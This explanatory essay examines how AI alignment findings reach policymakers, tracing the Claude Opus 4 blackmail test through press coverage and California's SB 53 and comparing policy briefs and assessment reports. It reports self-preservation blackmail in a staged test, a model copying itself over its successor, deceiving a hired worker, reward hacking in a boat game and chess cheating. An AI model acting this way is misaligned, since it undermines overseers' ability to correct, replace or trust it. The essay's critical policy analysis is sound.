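# Explaining AI Alignment Research to Policymakers and Experts in Other Fields

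## How alignment research reaches the people who make policy

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what the people responsible for them intend, and why systems sometimes do something else. Researchers publish their results in technical papers, and AI companies in long reports on their own products. Policymakers, including legislative staff and civil servants as well as elected politicians, mostly learn of these results from press stories, briefs, committee papers and short statements at hearings. Somebody rewrites the content for each of these. Translation is one kind of rewriting, in which a writer restates a technical finding so that an informed non-specialist can use it in a decision.

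### How developers train and test a model

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of the evidence written for governments, describes how general-purpose AI models are built. Such a model, the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a network of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. Developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the strengths when the network makes mistakes. This stage, called pre-training, runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples and reward or penalise its outputs based on what people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, whether the answer is correct. They then connect the model to other software,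 such as filters and web search, release the result, and keep updating it.

No specification describes how a model will behave, so developers have to find out by testing. A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make it fail. Neither method is conclusive. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which results before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk afterwards. They also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

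Alignment becomes a problem because developers can only reward what they can measure. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, once trained a system to play a boat-racing game for points. The system scored more by circling in a harbour, ramming other boats and catching fire, than it would have by winning the race. Alignment researchers try to find, explain and close gaps like this between intention and result. Many of them worry about loss of control, which is when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system.

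### Why the results are hard to state simply

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a developer's published account of a model and its test results. One test in the card became famous, and the software developer Simon Willison quoted the description of it on his blog. Testers gave the model access to emails implying that it would soon be taken offline and replaced, and that the engineer in charge of the switch was having an affair. They also told it to consider how its actions would affect its goals in the long term. When the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing the model's values, the model still tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the replacement had different values.

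Quartz also reported from the same card that the testers had designed the scenario so that "the model's only options were blackmail or accepting its replacement". The engineer was fictional. The 84% figure is the share of runs of this one staged scenario in which Claude attempted blackmail, and it changes if somebody rewrites a line in an email, so it is not the rate at which Claude blackmails people.

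The figure also applies only to one version of one model. According to the *Claude 4.1 System Card*, Anthropic's policy requires a new comprehensive assessment only when a model is "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. The company defines that as a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) on automated tests in risk-relevant areas, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Between full assessments, a reader may be relying on results for a model that the company has already replaced.

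Experts who agree on all of these facts disagree about what follows from them. In *Claude 4 You*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the blackmail result a warning sign for the future and, in the same sentence, "essentially impossible to trigger unless you're actively trying to". Both claims can be true, but a policymaker who hears only one will get a quite different picture of the risk from one who hears both.

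### Four readers

*How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, a mid-2026 Transformer article, quotes Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, on the typical request from a legislative aide: "my boss wants to do something on AI", with no further direction. An aide in this position needs to know which questions to ask and which answers to distrust. Congress once had an Office of Technology Assessment to help with this, which produced some 750 reports over 23 years before Congress abolished it in the 1990s. According to Transformer, company briefings now fill much of the gap, and their content tends to suit the companies.

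A regulator's lawyer has to apply a rule to a particular firm, perhaps in court, and wants definitions that hold up to challenge. An early draft of California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a law on the most capable AI models, would have let the state's Attorney General redefine which developers it covered. The draft set three aims for the definition: developers should be able to tell before training whether the rule applies, working this out should be simple, and outsiders should be able to check. "Trained with more than 10^26 operations" meets these aims much better than "tends to deceive its operators", which does badly on all three. This largely explains why legislators like compute thresholds, even though the number of operations is a poor direct measure of danger.

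Ministers choose among options that officials have prepared, and want to know how a finding relates to what their government has already promised. Two ministers wrote forewords to the same report by Bengio and colleagues. Kanishka Narayan of Britain wrote about trust, adoption and prosperity, while Ashwini Vaishnaw of India wrote about fair access to computing power and data.

A biologist on an advisory panel is an adjacent expert, a specialist who must judge AI claims from outside the field. Suppose she reads, as California legislators did in 2025, that students at MIT used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. She can judge better than an AI researcher whether naming four pathogens brings anyone close to a weapon. But she would also need to know which chatbots the students used and what the same students would have found with a search engine, and the summary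 the legislators read included neither.

### From paper to clause

When alignment research reaches a law, it usually passes from a paper to a laboratory's summary, then to a press report, a brief, testimony and finally a clause in the law. Readers can trace the blackmail test through most of these steps in the documents on SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025 according to the policy tracker AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

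Researchers write papers to convince other researchers, so they include many conditions and limits. A company's summary comes out with a product, so it also has to look candid without frightening customers. Anthropic first reported the blackmail result in a summary of this kind, not in a paper. Willison noted in *Agentic Misalignment* that the company gave a fuller account only after the press had spread the story. That account covered 16 models, and in it Anthropic stressed that the problem was not unique to its own.

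Journalists want something new that people will read. Fortune (2025) described the test conditions in the body of its story, including that the testers had left the model two real options. The BBC's headline, *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, doesn't mention a test, but the first sentence of the story does. Sherin Shibu's *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You* (Entrepreneur, 2025) went furthest by presenting a staged experiment as a prediction about the reader, though the line under the headline mentioned a choice between blackmail and deactivation.

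Legislative staff rewrote the finding next, in a bill analysis that serves the same purpose as a brief. They want to give members a usable account of the problem and the bill quickly. In July 2025 the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the model "blackmailed the engineer as a means of self-preservation". In the September version, the committee's *SB 53* (2025), they changed this to "indicated an intent to blackmail". Both versions place the behaviour in "research settings", but neither mentions the 84%, the instruction about goals or the two options. The same paragraph describes three other experiments, and the staff cite one research paper, two system cards and a story in *Time* for all four. Findings therefore don't pass from one kind of source to the next in a fixed order, because busy writers take them from whichever source is at hand.

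The research next reaches policymakers through testimony. Witnesses want votes, and they had two minutes each. At the July hearing, according to the CalMatters transcript, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman compared AI development to alchemy and summarized one developer's safety framework in a single sentence. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin complained that she had about a week to digest the material, which included a 53-page analysis. Nobody mentioned the blackmail test at the September hearing, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). When the committee's vice chair asked for the worst case, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, spoke of "models that want to create" nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

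People who draft laws want wording that courts can apply and enough legislators will vote for. SB 53 obliges developers to report "critical safety incidents", including a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. But this counts only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and, after the September amendments, only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a staged test like Anthropic's would therefore not be a reportable incident. The bill thus restores the distinction between staged tests and other incidents that the headlines had lost. The staff analysis does not state that the experiments produced the clause, and it attributes the bill's later narrowing to opponents' concerns.

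### Translation and its neighbours

Translation differs from the other kinds of writing in this chain in how the writer decides what to include. Journalists include what is new. Researchers writing for each other include whatever a colleague would need to repeat or attack the work, and they don't explain their vocabulary. Advocates include what supports their conclusion.

Advocates can still be accurate. Encode AI (2025), a co-sponsor of SB 53, announced the bill's amendments as "landmark AI legislation" with a "trust-but-verify" approach. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues against adopting the same law nationally, and correctly points out that the law's own text says it may go out of date. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by the campaign group ControlAI, gives advice on making a compelling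 pitch and reports that 80–85% of the parliamentarians the group met were only somewhat familiar with AI. A reader can learn a lot from all three by keeping in mind that each supports a particular conclusion and discounting for that.

A harder case is a summary that has a neutral tone, makes no recommendation and contains no false sentence, but cites only the alarming half of a literature. Each sentence may count as translation, but the summary as a whole does not, because the reader cannot tell whether four disturbing experiments are four out of four or four out of four hundred, and the decision may depend on that. This is true whatever the author's motives. A summary that cited only the reassuring half, to show that regulation is premature, would fail in the same way.

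The committee's paragraph on loss of control describes four experiments, all alarming. Besides the blackmail, a model misled a worker it was trying to hire, another copied itself over its successor, and others tried to cheat at chess. The staff then add that experts disagree considerably about the extent of the risk, partly because the body of evidence is small. By the standard just given, I think that sentence keeps the paragraph from being advocacy, but only barely, because members learn that sceptics exist but not what evidence they would point to. Some of that evidence was in a Fortune article the staff had already cited, which quoted Anthropic's finding that the model "generally prefers advancing its self-preservation via ethical means". Bengio and colleagues later gave both sides in one sentence, writing that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving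 in relevant areas.

### Three ways a translation fails

The most common failure in these documents is reporting a finding without the conditions under which it holds. The headlines about blackmail did this, and some summaries of California's SB 53 omit conditions in the law itself. The explainer *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* quotes the clause on deceptive models with its exception for evaluations. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI* (2025) leaves the exception out. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the incident as "a model deliberately evading developer safeguards", with no conditions. A company lawyer working from that phrase might report every successful red-teaming exercise to the state.

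A translation can also change what a term refers to. Wiener described "models that want to create" weapons, but the bill's category concerns models that give expert-level help with such weapons. The danger there comes from the people who ask for help, and a model with wishes of its own would call for different safeguards. Units can also be misstated. The law's threshold of 10^26 operations is a total over the whole of training, but in July the committee's staff at one point described it as operations per second, which is a speed. A machine that fast would reach the threshold in one second. A change in the meaning of "systemic risk" is harder to spot because both meanings are accepted. Bengio and colleagues use the term for harm from the widespread use of AI across society, and they warn that the European Union's AI Act uses it for large-scale harm from the models themselves. The July analysis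 uses both senses, several pages apart, without noting the difference.

Finally, a translation can be out of date. The committee's September list of modern frontier models still included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a few pages before the discussion of Claude 4. That mattered little, but two errors in the Future of Privacy Forum's summary of the finished law are more serious. According to the summary, loss of control is reportable when it causes major property damage, and contractors are protected as whistleblowers. Both details match the July draft, but legislators had removed them by September, so a contractor who trusted the summary could speak up and find that the law did not protect him. Checking against a source will not always catch this kind of error, because the claim may accurately reflect a source that is now out of date.

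## Policy briefs and technical primers

A policy brief is a short document that sets out a problem, the evidence and usually some options, for a reader who must decide soon. A technical primer explains how a technology works and doesn't argue for a policy. An official choosing between two rules on reporting AI incidents needs a brief, while a new committee clerk who has never come across the term "post-training" needs a primer first and may go back to it for months.

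A policy brief puts the decision at the top and runs only a few pages, because the reader may stop at any point. A primer starts with definitions and builds on them, so its length depends on how much the reader already knows. When experts disagree about whether AI systems might escape human control, a primer need only report the disagreement and explain the reasons for it. A brief also has to say whether the disagreement affects the decision. For example, if the same reporting rule makes sense on every view, the official can adopt it without resolving the dispute.

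### Three documents

Documents often combine a policy brief with a technical primer. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* is an eight-page booklet from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a US policy research group. Andrew Reddie, Oliver Stephenson and Yong-Bee Lim wrote it to go with a longer May 2026 report that FAS produced with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology.

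The first half is mostly a primer. It opens with three views of AI: that it is largely hype, that it may lead to superintelligence, or that it is a powerful but "normal" technology which institutions will absorb over decades. It then introduces a method from national security that treats risk as a function of threat (who acts, and why), vulnerability (where systems can fail) and consequence (what happens when they do). In the example of a cyberattack, AI cuts the time and expertise an attacker needs, complex networks and gullible people provide the openings, and a small breach can spread through infrastructure. The primer then considers this example from all three views. People who think AI is largely hype will find the concern overrated, those who see it as a "normal" technology will expect defences to spread in time, and those who expect superintelligence will want radical regulation soon.

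The most useful part is a list of five questions to ask anyone proposing a policy. Two of them are what evidence would change the proposer's mind, and whether that evidence is likely to arrive before the chance to act has gone. An aide who knows no machine learning could use the questions immediately.

The second half is a brief, and it is weaker. It makes six recommendations and a general call for more government expertise, designed to hold whichever view of AI turns out to be right. But FAS gives no costs, and the only office it proposes for any of the work is CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. FAS would also struggle to answer another of the five questions, what evidence the proposer relies on, because the booklet contains no test result for any AI system. The booklet also asserts, without a source, that "most failures will not come from models in isolation". That may be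 right, but it implicitly takes a side in a dispute that the booklet had presented as open.

*Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023), an older British example, has the opposite layout. Staff at a research centre of the Alan Turing Institute and at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, wrote it for the UK government shortly before the first global summit on AI safety. It is called a briefing paper, though it runs to more than 40 pages. The recommendations come before the introduction, and the account of how risks arise starts only on page 15, so a reader who stops early still knows what the paper recommends.

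Janjeva and colleagues sort risks by when they start: during design and training, when people first use a system, or as it spreads through society. This helps officials see where a rule would have to apply. They also define terms in passing, describing autonomous agents in parentheses as systems that "generate a sequence of tasks to complete until a goal is reached". But they chose not to measure or compare the risks. The summary has nine specific recommendations, from collecting reports of AI incidents to keeping autonomous agents out of critical infrastructure, but it addresses them all to "policymakers" in general and doesn't indicate which to prioritize.

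Parliamentary research services write briefings that are closer to pure primers. The House of Lords Library prepared one for a debate on whether advanced AI will stay controllable, after the head of MI5 had warned of autonomous systems that might evade human oversight. It begins with the exact question before the House and defines AI in one sentence as the ability of computers to do tasks that normally require human intelligence. The definition is easy to read, but it leaves out that developers train these systems instead of programming them, which members need to know to understand why control might fail. For more on the risks, the Library refers members to its own briefing of July 2023. People keep primers for longer than briefs, so the primer they are using is more likely to be old.

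### What practitioners advise

In early 2026 the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, ran a competition to encourage people to write the kind of advice that ministers receive. The competition's organiser, who had worked on government policy, complained that most AI policy papers review technical risks and add some high-level suggestions. The official who gets such a paper may have 15 minutes to read it and 48 hours to make a recommendation.

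Entrants received five forecasts, on subjects such as autonomous weapons and job losses in finance and IT. They chose one and filled in a three- or four-page template covering the background, up to three options, and a recommendation. For each option, they described the costs, the risks and how to implement it. One option could be to do nothing. A panel with experience in fields including energy and national security graded the 29 submissions. The template makes writers explain how to carry out a proposal, which reviews of risks tend not to do. However, the panel's grades can't show whether a minister would have made a better decision with the winning entry than with an ordinary review.

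ControlAI, a British campaign group, has more contact with readers. Its adviser Leticia García Martínez briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. ControlAI advises replacing jargon with a plain account of what happens, and explaining how AI systems work before saying that some of them scheme. Politicians also have to defend a position in their own words, so a dense argument that convinces them is of little use if they can't repeat it later. When García Martínez brought press articles to meetings, parliamentarians often asked to keep them.

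*What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* (García Martínez, 2026) draws on another 70 or so meetings. After one parliamentarian interrupted an explanation to ask "what can I do about it?", García Martínez began bringing up possible next steps much earlier. She also found that a politician's party affected the meetings less than she had expected.

About one in three of the lawmakers in the first group went on to support ControlAI's campaign statement, which describes AI as an extinction risk and calls for regulation. That rate is striking because staffers had predicted nobody would sign. But these lawmakers had agreed to a meeting, and nobody knows how many would have signed after a worse briefing or a single email. Signing also shows agreement more than understanding. Still, ControlAI does have access to lawmakers. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament,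 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath thanked ControlAI for its support when he opened a Lords debate on a moratorium on superintelligent AI.

### What the experiments measured

Unlike these accounts, randomised trials can show what would have happened without the briefing. Few of these trials concern AI, and they measure quite different things.

Email opens are the weakest measure of a policy brief's success. *Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails—but only Democrats* (2022) reports a trial in which researchers sent US state legislators material on childhood trauma. Adding economic figures to data on a legislator's own state made legislators 42.6% more likely to view the first email, but did not affect how many clicked through to the policy brief or asked for a consultation.

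*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes a trial of different ways to engage state legislators on AI. In late 2021, the researchers worked with a think tank to email about 7,300 legislators, sending each one of six messages at random. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave neutral facts and a fact sheet, and a control version only described the think tank. Each type came in two versions, one stressing competition and the other ethics. The researchers counted a legislator as engaged if he or she clicked on the material, clicked to register for a webinar or attended it.

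The abstract of the full paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, reports that expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control message and stories raised it by 34%. The researchers concluded that the two work equally well. Both figures are relative, and the abstract gives no starting rate, so a 34% rise could be from 3% to about 4% or from 30% to about 40%. The trial also can't show that anyone learned anything or changed their mind. Yet in their article for general readers, Schiff and Schiff call stories "at least as persuasive as expert information", which presents a finding about clicks as one about persuasion.

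The best evidence that research changes what governments do comes from a study in Brazil that was not about AI. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with municipal leaders. In the larger one, at a convention for newly elected mayors, the researchers invited a random 881 of 1,818 to a session on taxpayer reminder letters, which earlier trials had shown to increase tax payments. An instructor presented the findings for 30 minutes without jargon or regression tables, took questions for 15, and handed out a printed brief. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities. In the control group, 32% used reminders, and attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points.

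This is a much more demanding outcome than a click, because a town had to act. But the researchers had picked a policy that was cheap, easy and politically harmless, and a trusted association of municipalities hosted the session. They did not observe whether more people paid their taxes. They also could not rule out that mayors would have done the same if someone had recommended the letters without presenting any evidence.

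In the other experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 officials, mostly mayors, to estimate how much an early childhood programme would help in their own town, and then showed many of them the result of a real study. On average the officials moved their estimates towards the result, though about a quarter didn't change theirs at all. They gave more weight to larger studies, but the difference was much smaller than a standard statistical model implies. A study from Colombia had 10.9 times as many participants as one from Jamaica, so under the model officials should have given it 10.9 times as much weight relative to their earlier beliefs. They gave it 1.8 times as much. A brief should therefore say in words when a study is too small to rely on, as well as giving the sample size.

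### Should a brief recommend anything?

One reason for a brief to make a recommendation is that it saves the reader time. An official with two days to advise a minister has to end up with a recommendation, and a paper that only lists considerations leaves the hardest part of the work to the official. Making a recommendation also forces the writer to work out practical details. When the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, drafted a model bill, one of the questions it heard most was which department would run the proposed new office. The group had to study how three departments were organised, and learned that the standards agency NIST did not want to enforce anything. A review of the academic literature would probably not have revealed this.

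Some groups go further and draft legislation. ControlAI drew up a bill against developing superintelligence, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The law firm adds that bills introduced by individual members rather than the government very rarely become law.

The case against is that readers discount what an interested party tells them. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, tested this in a southern US state legislature with 16 bills on veterans' affairs. A disabled veteran who campaigned on these issues briefed some legislators in person, and a staff member of the legislature's veterans' caucus gave others the same information. The staffer's briefings made legislators about 4 percentage points more likely to put their names to a bill. (The raw gap was over 10 points, but by chance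 the staffer had been assigned a different mix of bills.) The campaigner's briefings had no detectable effect.

Three further experiments, in which lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators in a northern state, also found no effect, but they are weaker evidence. In the last one, no legislator in either group posted the message of support that the researchers were counting, so a small effect would have been nearly impossible to detect. The veterans experiment is also limited because it compared one campaigner with one staffer, and the staffer may just have been better at it. Zelizer had found a similar effect in the same legislature a year earlier. In *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, he says he held those meetings for a caucus and briefed about 75 legislators on four bills each, picked at random.

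These experiments offer evidence about the effect of who is speaking, but none of them varied whether the briefing contained a recommendation. They suggest that a known campaign group gains little by leaving its recommendation out, because legislators already discount what it tells them. By contrast, a parliamentary library's information is effective because members of every party trust the library, and it could lose that trust by making a recommendation.

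American non-profits also have a legal reason for caution. Charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code can receive tax-deductible donations, but trying to influence legislation may not be a substantial part of their activities. They can still make recommendations, though many researchers think they can't. The tax rules allow non-partisan analysis to advocate a viewpoint if it includes a "sufficiently full and fair exposition of the pertinent facts" for readers to reach their own conclusion. A charity can therefore write that banning exports of one AI chip while allowing a slightly restricted version achieves little, but urging a senator to vote for a particular bill without such an analysis is lobbying.

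Like the test that separates translation from advocacy, this one depends on whether the reader could use the document to disagree with its author. It is hard to pass in four pages because a full explanation takes space, so a short brief may need a longer report behind it. For groups outside government, the best compromise seems to be the Swift Centre's order, which puts the evidence first, then several options with their costs, and finally a recommendation labelled as such. An official who rejects the recommendation can then still use the evidence and the options.

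### From abstract to brief

The Brazilian study can serve as a worked example. Hjort and colleagues open their abstract by asking whether research can change leaders' beliefs and policies, and mention experiments with 2,150 municipalities. They report that mayors will pay to learn the results of studies, change their beliefs in response, and value large studies more but don't distinguish between rich and poor countries. Finally, they write that informing mayors about reminder letters made adoption 10 percentage points more likely. Suppose that an official has to decide whether her department should pay for research briefings on AI for mayors. A paragraph of 120 words for her might read:

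Briefing local leaders on research probably changes what some of them do, at least when the policy is cheap and uncontroversial. In a trial in Brazil, researchers invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session on evidence that reminder letters make more people pay their taxes. One to two years later, 32% of towns in the comparison group were using reminders. An invitation raised that share by about 4 percentage points. Only 38% of invited mayors came, so the effect of attending was larger, about 10 points, though it could be anywhere between zero and 20. The trial did not test costly or disputed policies, such as regulating AI. It also did not test whether recommending the letters without presenting the evidence would have worked as well.

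The summary leaves out the opening question because the official already has her own. It leaves out the figure of 2,150 because that number covers both experiments, and putting it next to the result on letters would make that trial look bigger than it was. The mayors' willingness to pay is irrelevant if the department's briefings will be free. The summary also omits the change in the mayors' beliefs, since the researchers measured it within minutes and the official cares about what mayors do afterwards. The finding on how mayors weigh large and small studies belongs in a note to whoever writes the briefings.

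These cuts remove the whole first experiment, yet the paragraph is longer than the abstract, which has just under 100 words, because it includes the conditions on the second experiment. The most important is the difference between inviting mayors and having them attend. *Measuring the impact of information on mayors' policy decisions*, by Hjort, Moreira and Santini, gives both effects, but its abstract gives only the larger. If an invitation adds 4 points on average and only 38% of those invited attend, the effect on those who attended must be about 4 ÷ 0.38, or roughly 10 points. Since a department can't make mayors attend, the 4-point effect is the one to use for planning.

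The range from zero to 20 replaces a standard error of 5.3 points, which would mean nothing to most officials. The 95% interval, roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from just below zero to just under 21. The first sentence includes "probably" because that interval contains zero. It also includes the limit to cheap and uncontroversial policies, in case she reads no further.

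The most debatable cut is how the researchers knew which towns used reminders, and this is the condition to put back if there is room for ten more words. They asked officials by telephone and did not check the letters themselves, and mayors who had attended the session might have wanted to give the expected answer. But the result was almost the same among tax officials, who had less reason to please anyone.

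## Scientific assessment reports

In a scientific assessment report, a group of experts mandated by governments synthesizes the evidence. Whereas the brief on Brazilian mayors used one study to inform one decision, assessment authors try to cover a whole field for dozens of governments that want different things from the report. This is one reason they usually don't make recommendations.

### From mandate to publication

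The *International AI Safety Report* began in November 2023, when governments at a summit in Bletchley Park, England, asked for a shared account of the evidence on advanced AI. Britain commissioned the work, according to the press release *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* from the report's Office of the Chair. The chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute and at Mila, the Montreal research institute Bengio founded, run the secretariat.

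Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition had covered in January 2025. A team of just over 30 then drafted the chapters from research published before December 2025, and specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft went to a panel of government-nominated experts, a group of senior advisers, and reviewers from civil society and industry. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses.

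The writers had joint discretion over the content, for which the chair has "ultimate responsibility", and they adopted comments "where appropriate". Members of the government-nominated panel gave only technical feedback, so they could object to a sentence but not block it.

Other people often describe this arrangement less exactly. More than 100 experts contributed, but most advised or reviewed rather than wrote. The press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), describes the report as backed by a panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. A day later Fattahi (2026), in a commentary also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*, wrote that over 30 countries backed the report itself. In fact, 29 countries and three organisations nominated panel members, and Bengio and colleagues state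 that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government. A minister who read only the commentary could reasonably think that 30 governments had agreed to the contents.

China nominated a panel member in 2026 and the United States did not. Bengio said that American officials had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one.

### Summaries and updates

Few ministers will read the full report, which according to Fattahi has 220 pages and 1,451 references. Bengio and colleagues therefore also provide a three-page executive summary and an extended summary for policymakers. Each section of the full text opens with a box of "key information" and ends with challenges for policymakers. On loss of control, for example, they explain that restricting AI in critical settings may reduce its benefits, while allowing it widely may increase the risk if safeguards fail,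 but they don't say which mistake would be worse.

A yearly report ages quickly in this field, so the team issued two updates between editions, one on capabilities in October 2025 and one on safeguards and risk management in November. The second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that at least 12 companies had Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards a company intends to use as its models improve. That was more than twice as many as a year earlier. The press release, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, added that their effect in practice remained uncertain. The 2026 edition also gives the figure of 12 companies, so officials who read the update had it ten weeks earlier.

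### The UN panel

The United Nations has set up its own body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with more formal rules. The UN General Assembly adopted the founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025. Under the resolution, the panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Secretary-General recommends a list of candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints the members. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The panel must deliver one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and can add thematic briefs, but it may not cover military uses of AI.

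The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Their preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). It covers seven domains:

- AI science, advances and trajectories
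- applications in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

This is a much wider range than the *International AI Safety Report* covers, in about a quarter of the length. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the text as a "broad consensus among its members", none of whom has to endorse every point. The panel adopts the term "evidence dilemma" from Bengio and colleagues, who use it for the choice between acting too early on weak evidence and acting too late. The panel's executive summary mentions only the danger of acting too late.

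The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* offers the executive summary in six languages but the full text only in English and French. The next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Meanwhile, the panel issues thematic briefs, and one from September 2026 has drawn criticism.

### What line-by-line approval would change

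The usual model for bodies like these is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988. Its scientists write long reports, answer comments from experts and governments, and submit the result for governments to accept as a whole. For the Summary for Policymakers, government delegates meet the authors for a week or more and go through the draft line by line, and a sentence stays only if no government still objects. The authors can refuse any change that contradicts the underlying chapters. Governments don't approve the wording of reports from either AI body, though they appoint the members of the UN's AI panel and nominate advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*.

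A government that has approved a sentence in a report can't easily dismiss it later as the opinion of a few scientists. At the Dubai climate conference in 2023, countries included in their joint decision the IPCC's finding that keeping warming to 1.5°C requires cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 43% between 2019 and 2030. But governments don't always stand by what they approve. In October 2018 they approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming, and two months later the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let a climate conference "welcome" that report.

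Approval also takes time. The cut-off for new papers in the IPCC's 2021 volume on physical science was the end of January, and the volume came out in August, a little over six months later. Bengio and colleagues published about two months after their cut-off. Approval doesn't account for all of this four-month difference, but four months matter more in AI than in climate science. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, four extra months would put a report another half to full doubling behind.

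The other drawback is blandness. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the IPCC's chapter on international agreements, complained in 2014 that delegates had deleted about three-quarters of the summary's text on that chapter, because they would only approve wording that made no government uncomfortable. A report on AI would give delegates many similar reasons to delete text. The UN panel's executive summary gives the American and Chinese shares of the world's top AI supercomputers (75% and 15%) and warns that concentrated AI capabilities could enable "authoritarian capture". It's hard to imagine both governments approving that passage unchanged.

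For now, the bodies that write AI assessment reports seem right not to have governments approve them line by line. Governments have no AI treaty to negotiate, so they have little need yet to commit to a shared set of facts. If negotiations began, it would matter more that governments saw the findings as their own. They could then approve a short summary while the experts kept control of the rest of the report.

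### One disagreement at three lengths

An executive summary can omit a disagreement among experts even without government involvement. In the body of the 2026 report's eight-page section on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues write that experts disagree about how likely and how severe such scenarios are. Some experts think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible, and the report cites six works for this view. Others find such catastrophes implausible, either because they expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report cites four works for this second view.

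In the key information box at the start of the section, the writers say that expert opinion "varies greatly". They leave the sceptics' two arguments out of the box, but they do explain that the disagreement comes from different expectations about future systems' capabilities, their tendencies and how people will deploy them.

The executive summary doesn't mention the disagreement. Apart from a definition and the warning about models that recognise tests, it includes only the sentence saying that current systems lack the capabilities but are improving. That sentence is a balanced account of the systems of the time, but it suggests that the capabilities will eventually arrive, which some of the sceptics deny. The summary also leaves out extinction, so its omissions don't all favour the more worried side.

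Lack of space can't fully explain this, because the next paragraph of the summary includes both positions in a dispute among economists about jobs. "Experts disagree about whether future systems will ever have them" would have added ten words.

Even the full text doesn't indicate how many experts hold each view. "Some" and "others" could be two halves of the field or a handful of people against everyone else, and the number of works cited on each side doesn't show which. IPCC authors use a defined scale on which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. The scale measures how probable a finding is, not how many scientists accept it, but it stops readers from supplying their own meaning for "likely".

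The UN panel's executive summary is more one-sided on the same subject. The panel writes that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems "are lacking" and that evidence of agents violating instructions is accumulating. It doesn't mention any expert who considers catastrophe implausible, although it describes its mandate as documenting both consensus and disagreements.

### Who writes, and from what point of view

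Bengio and colleagues explain what the writers did but not who recruited them or how. This matters because whoever picks the writers can settle much of the content before drafting starts. However, the list of contributors is public and includes people who disagree with Bengio. Sayash Kapoor, in the writing group, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, are the best-known proponents of the view that AI is a "normal" technology. But the writers were free to ignore an adviser. The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments with the authors' responses. The *International AI Safety Report* does not, so outsiders can't tell whether Narayanan's advice changed anything.

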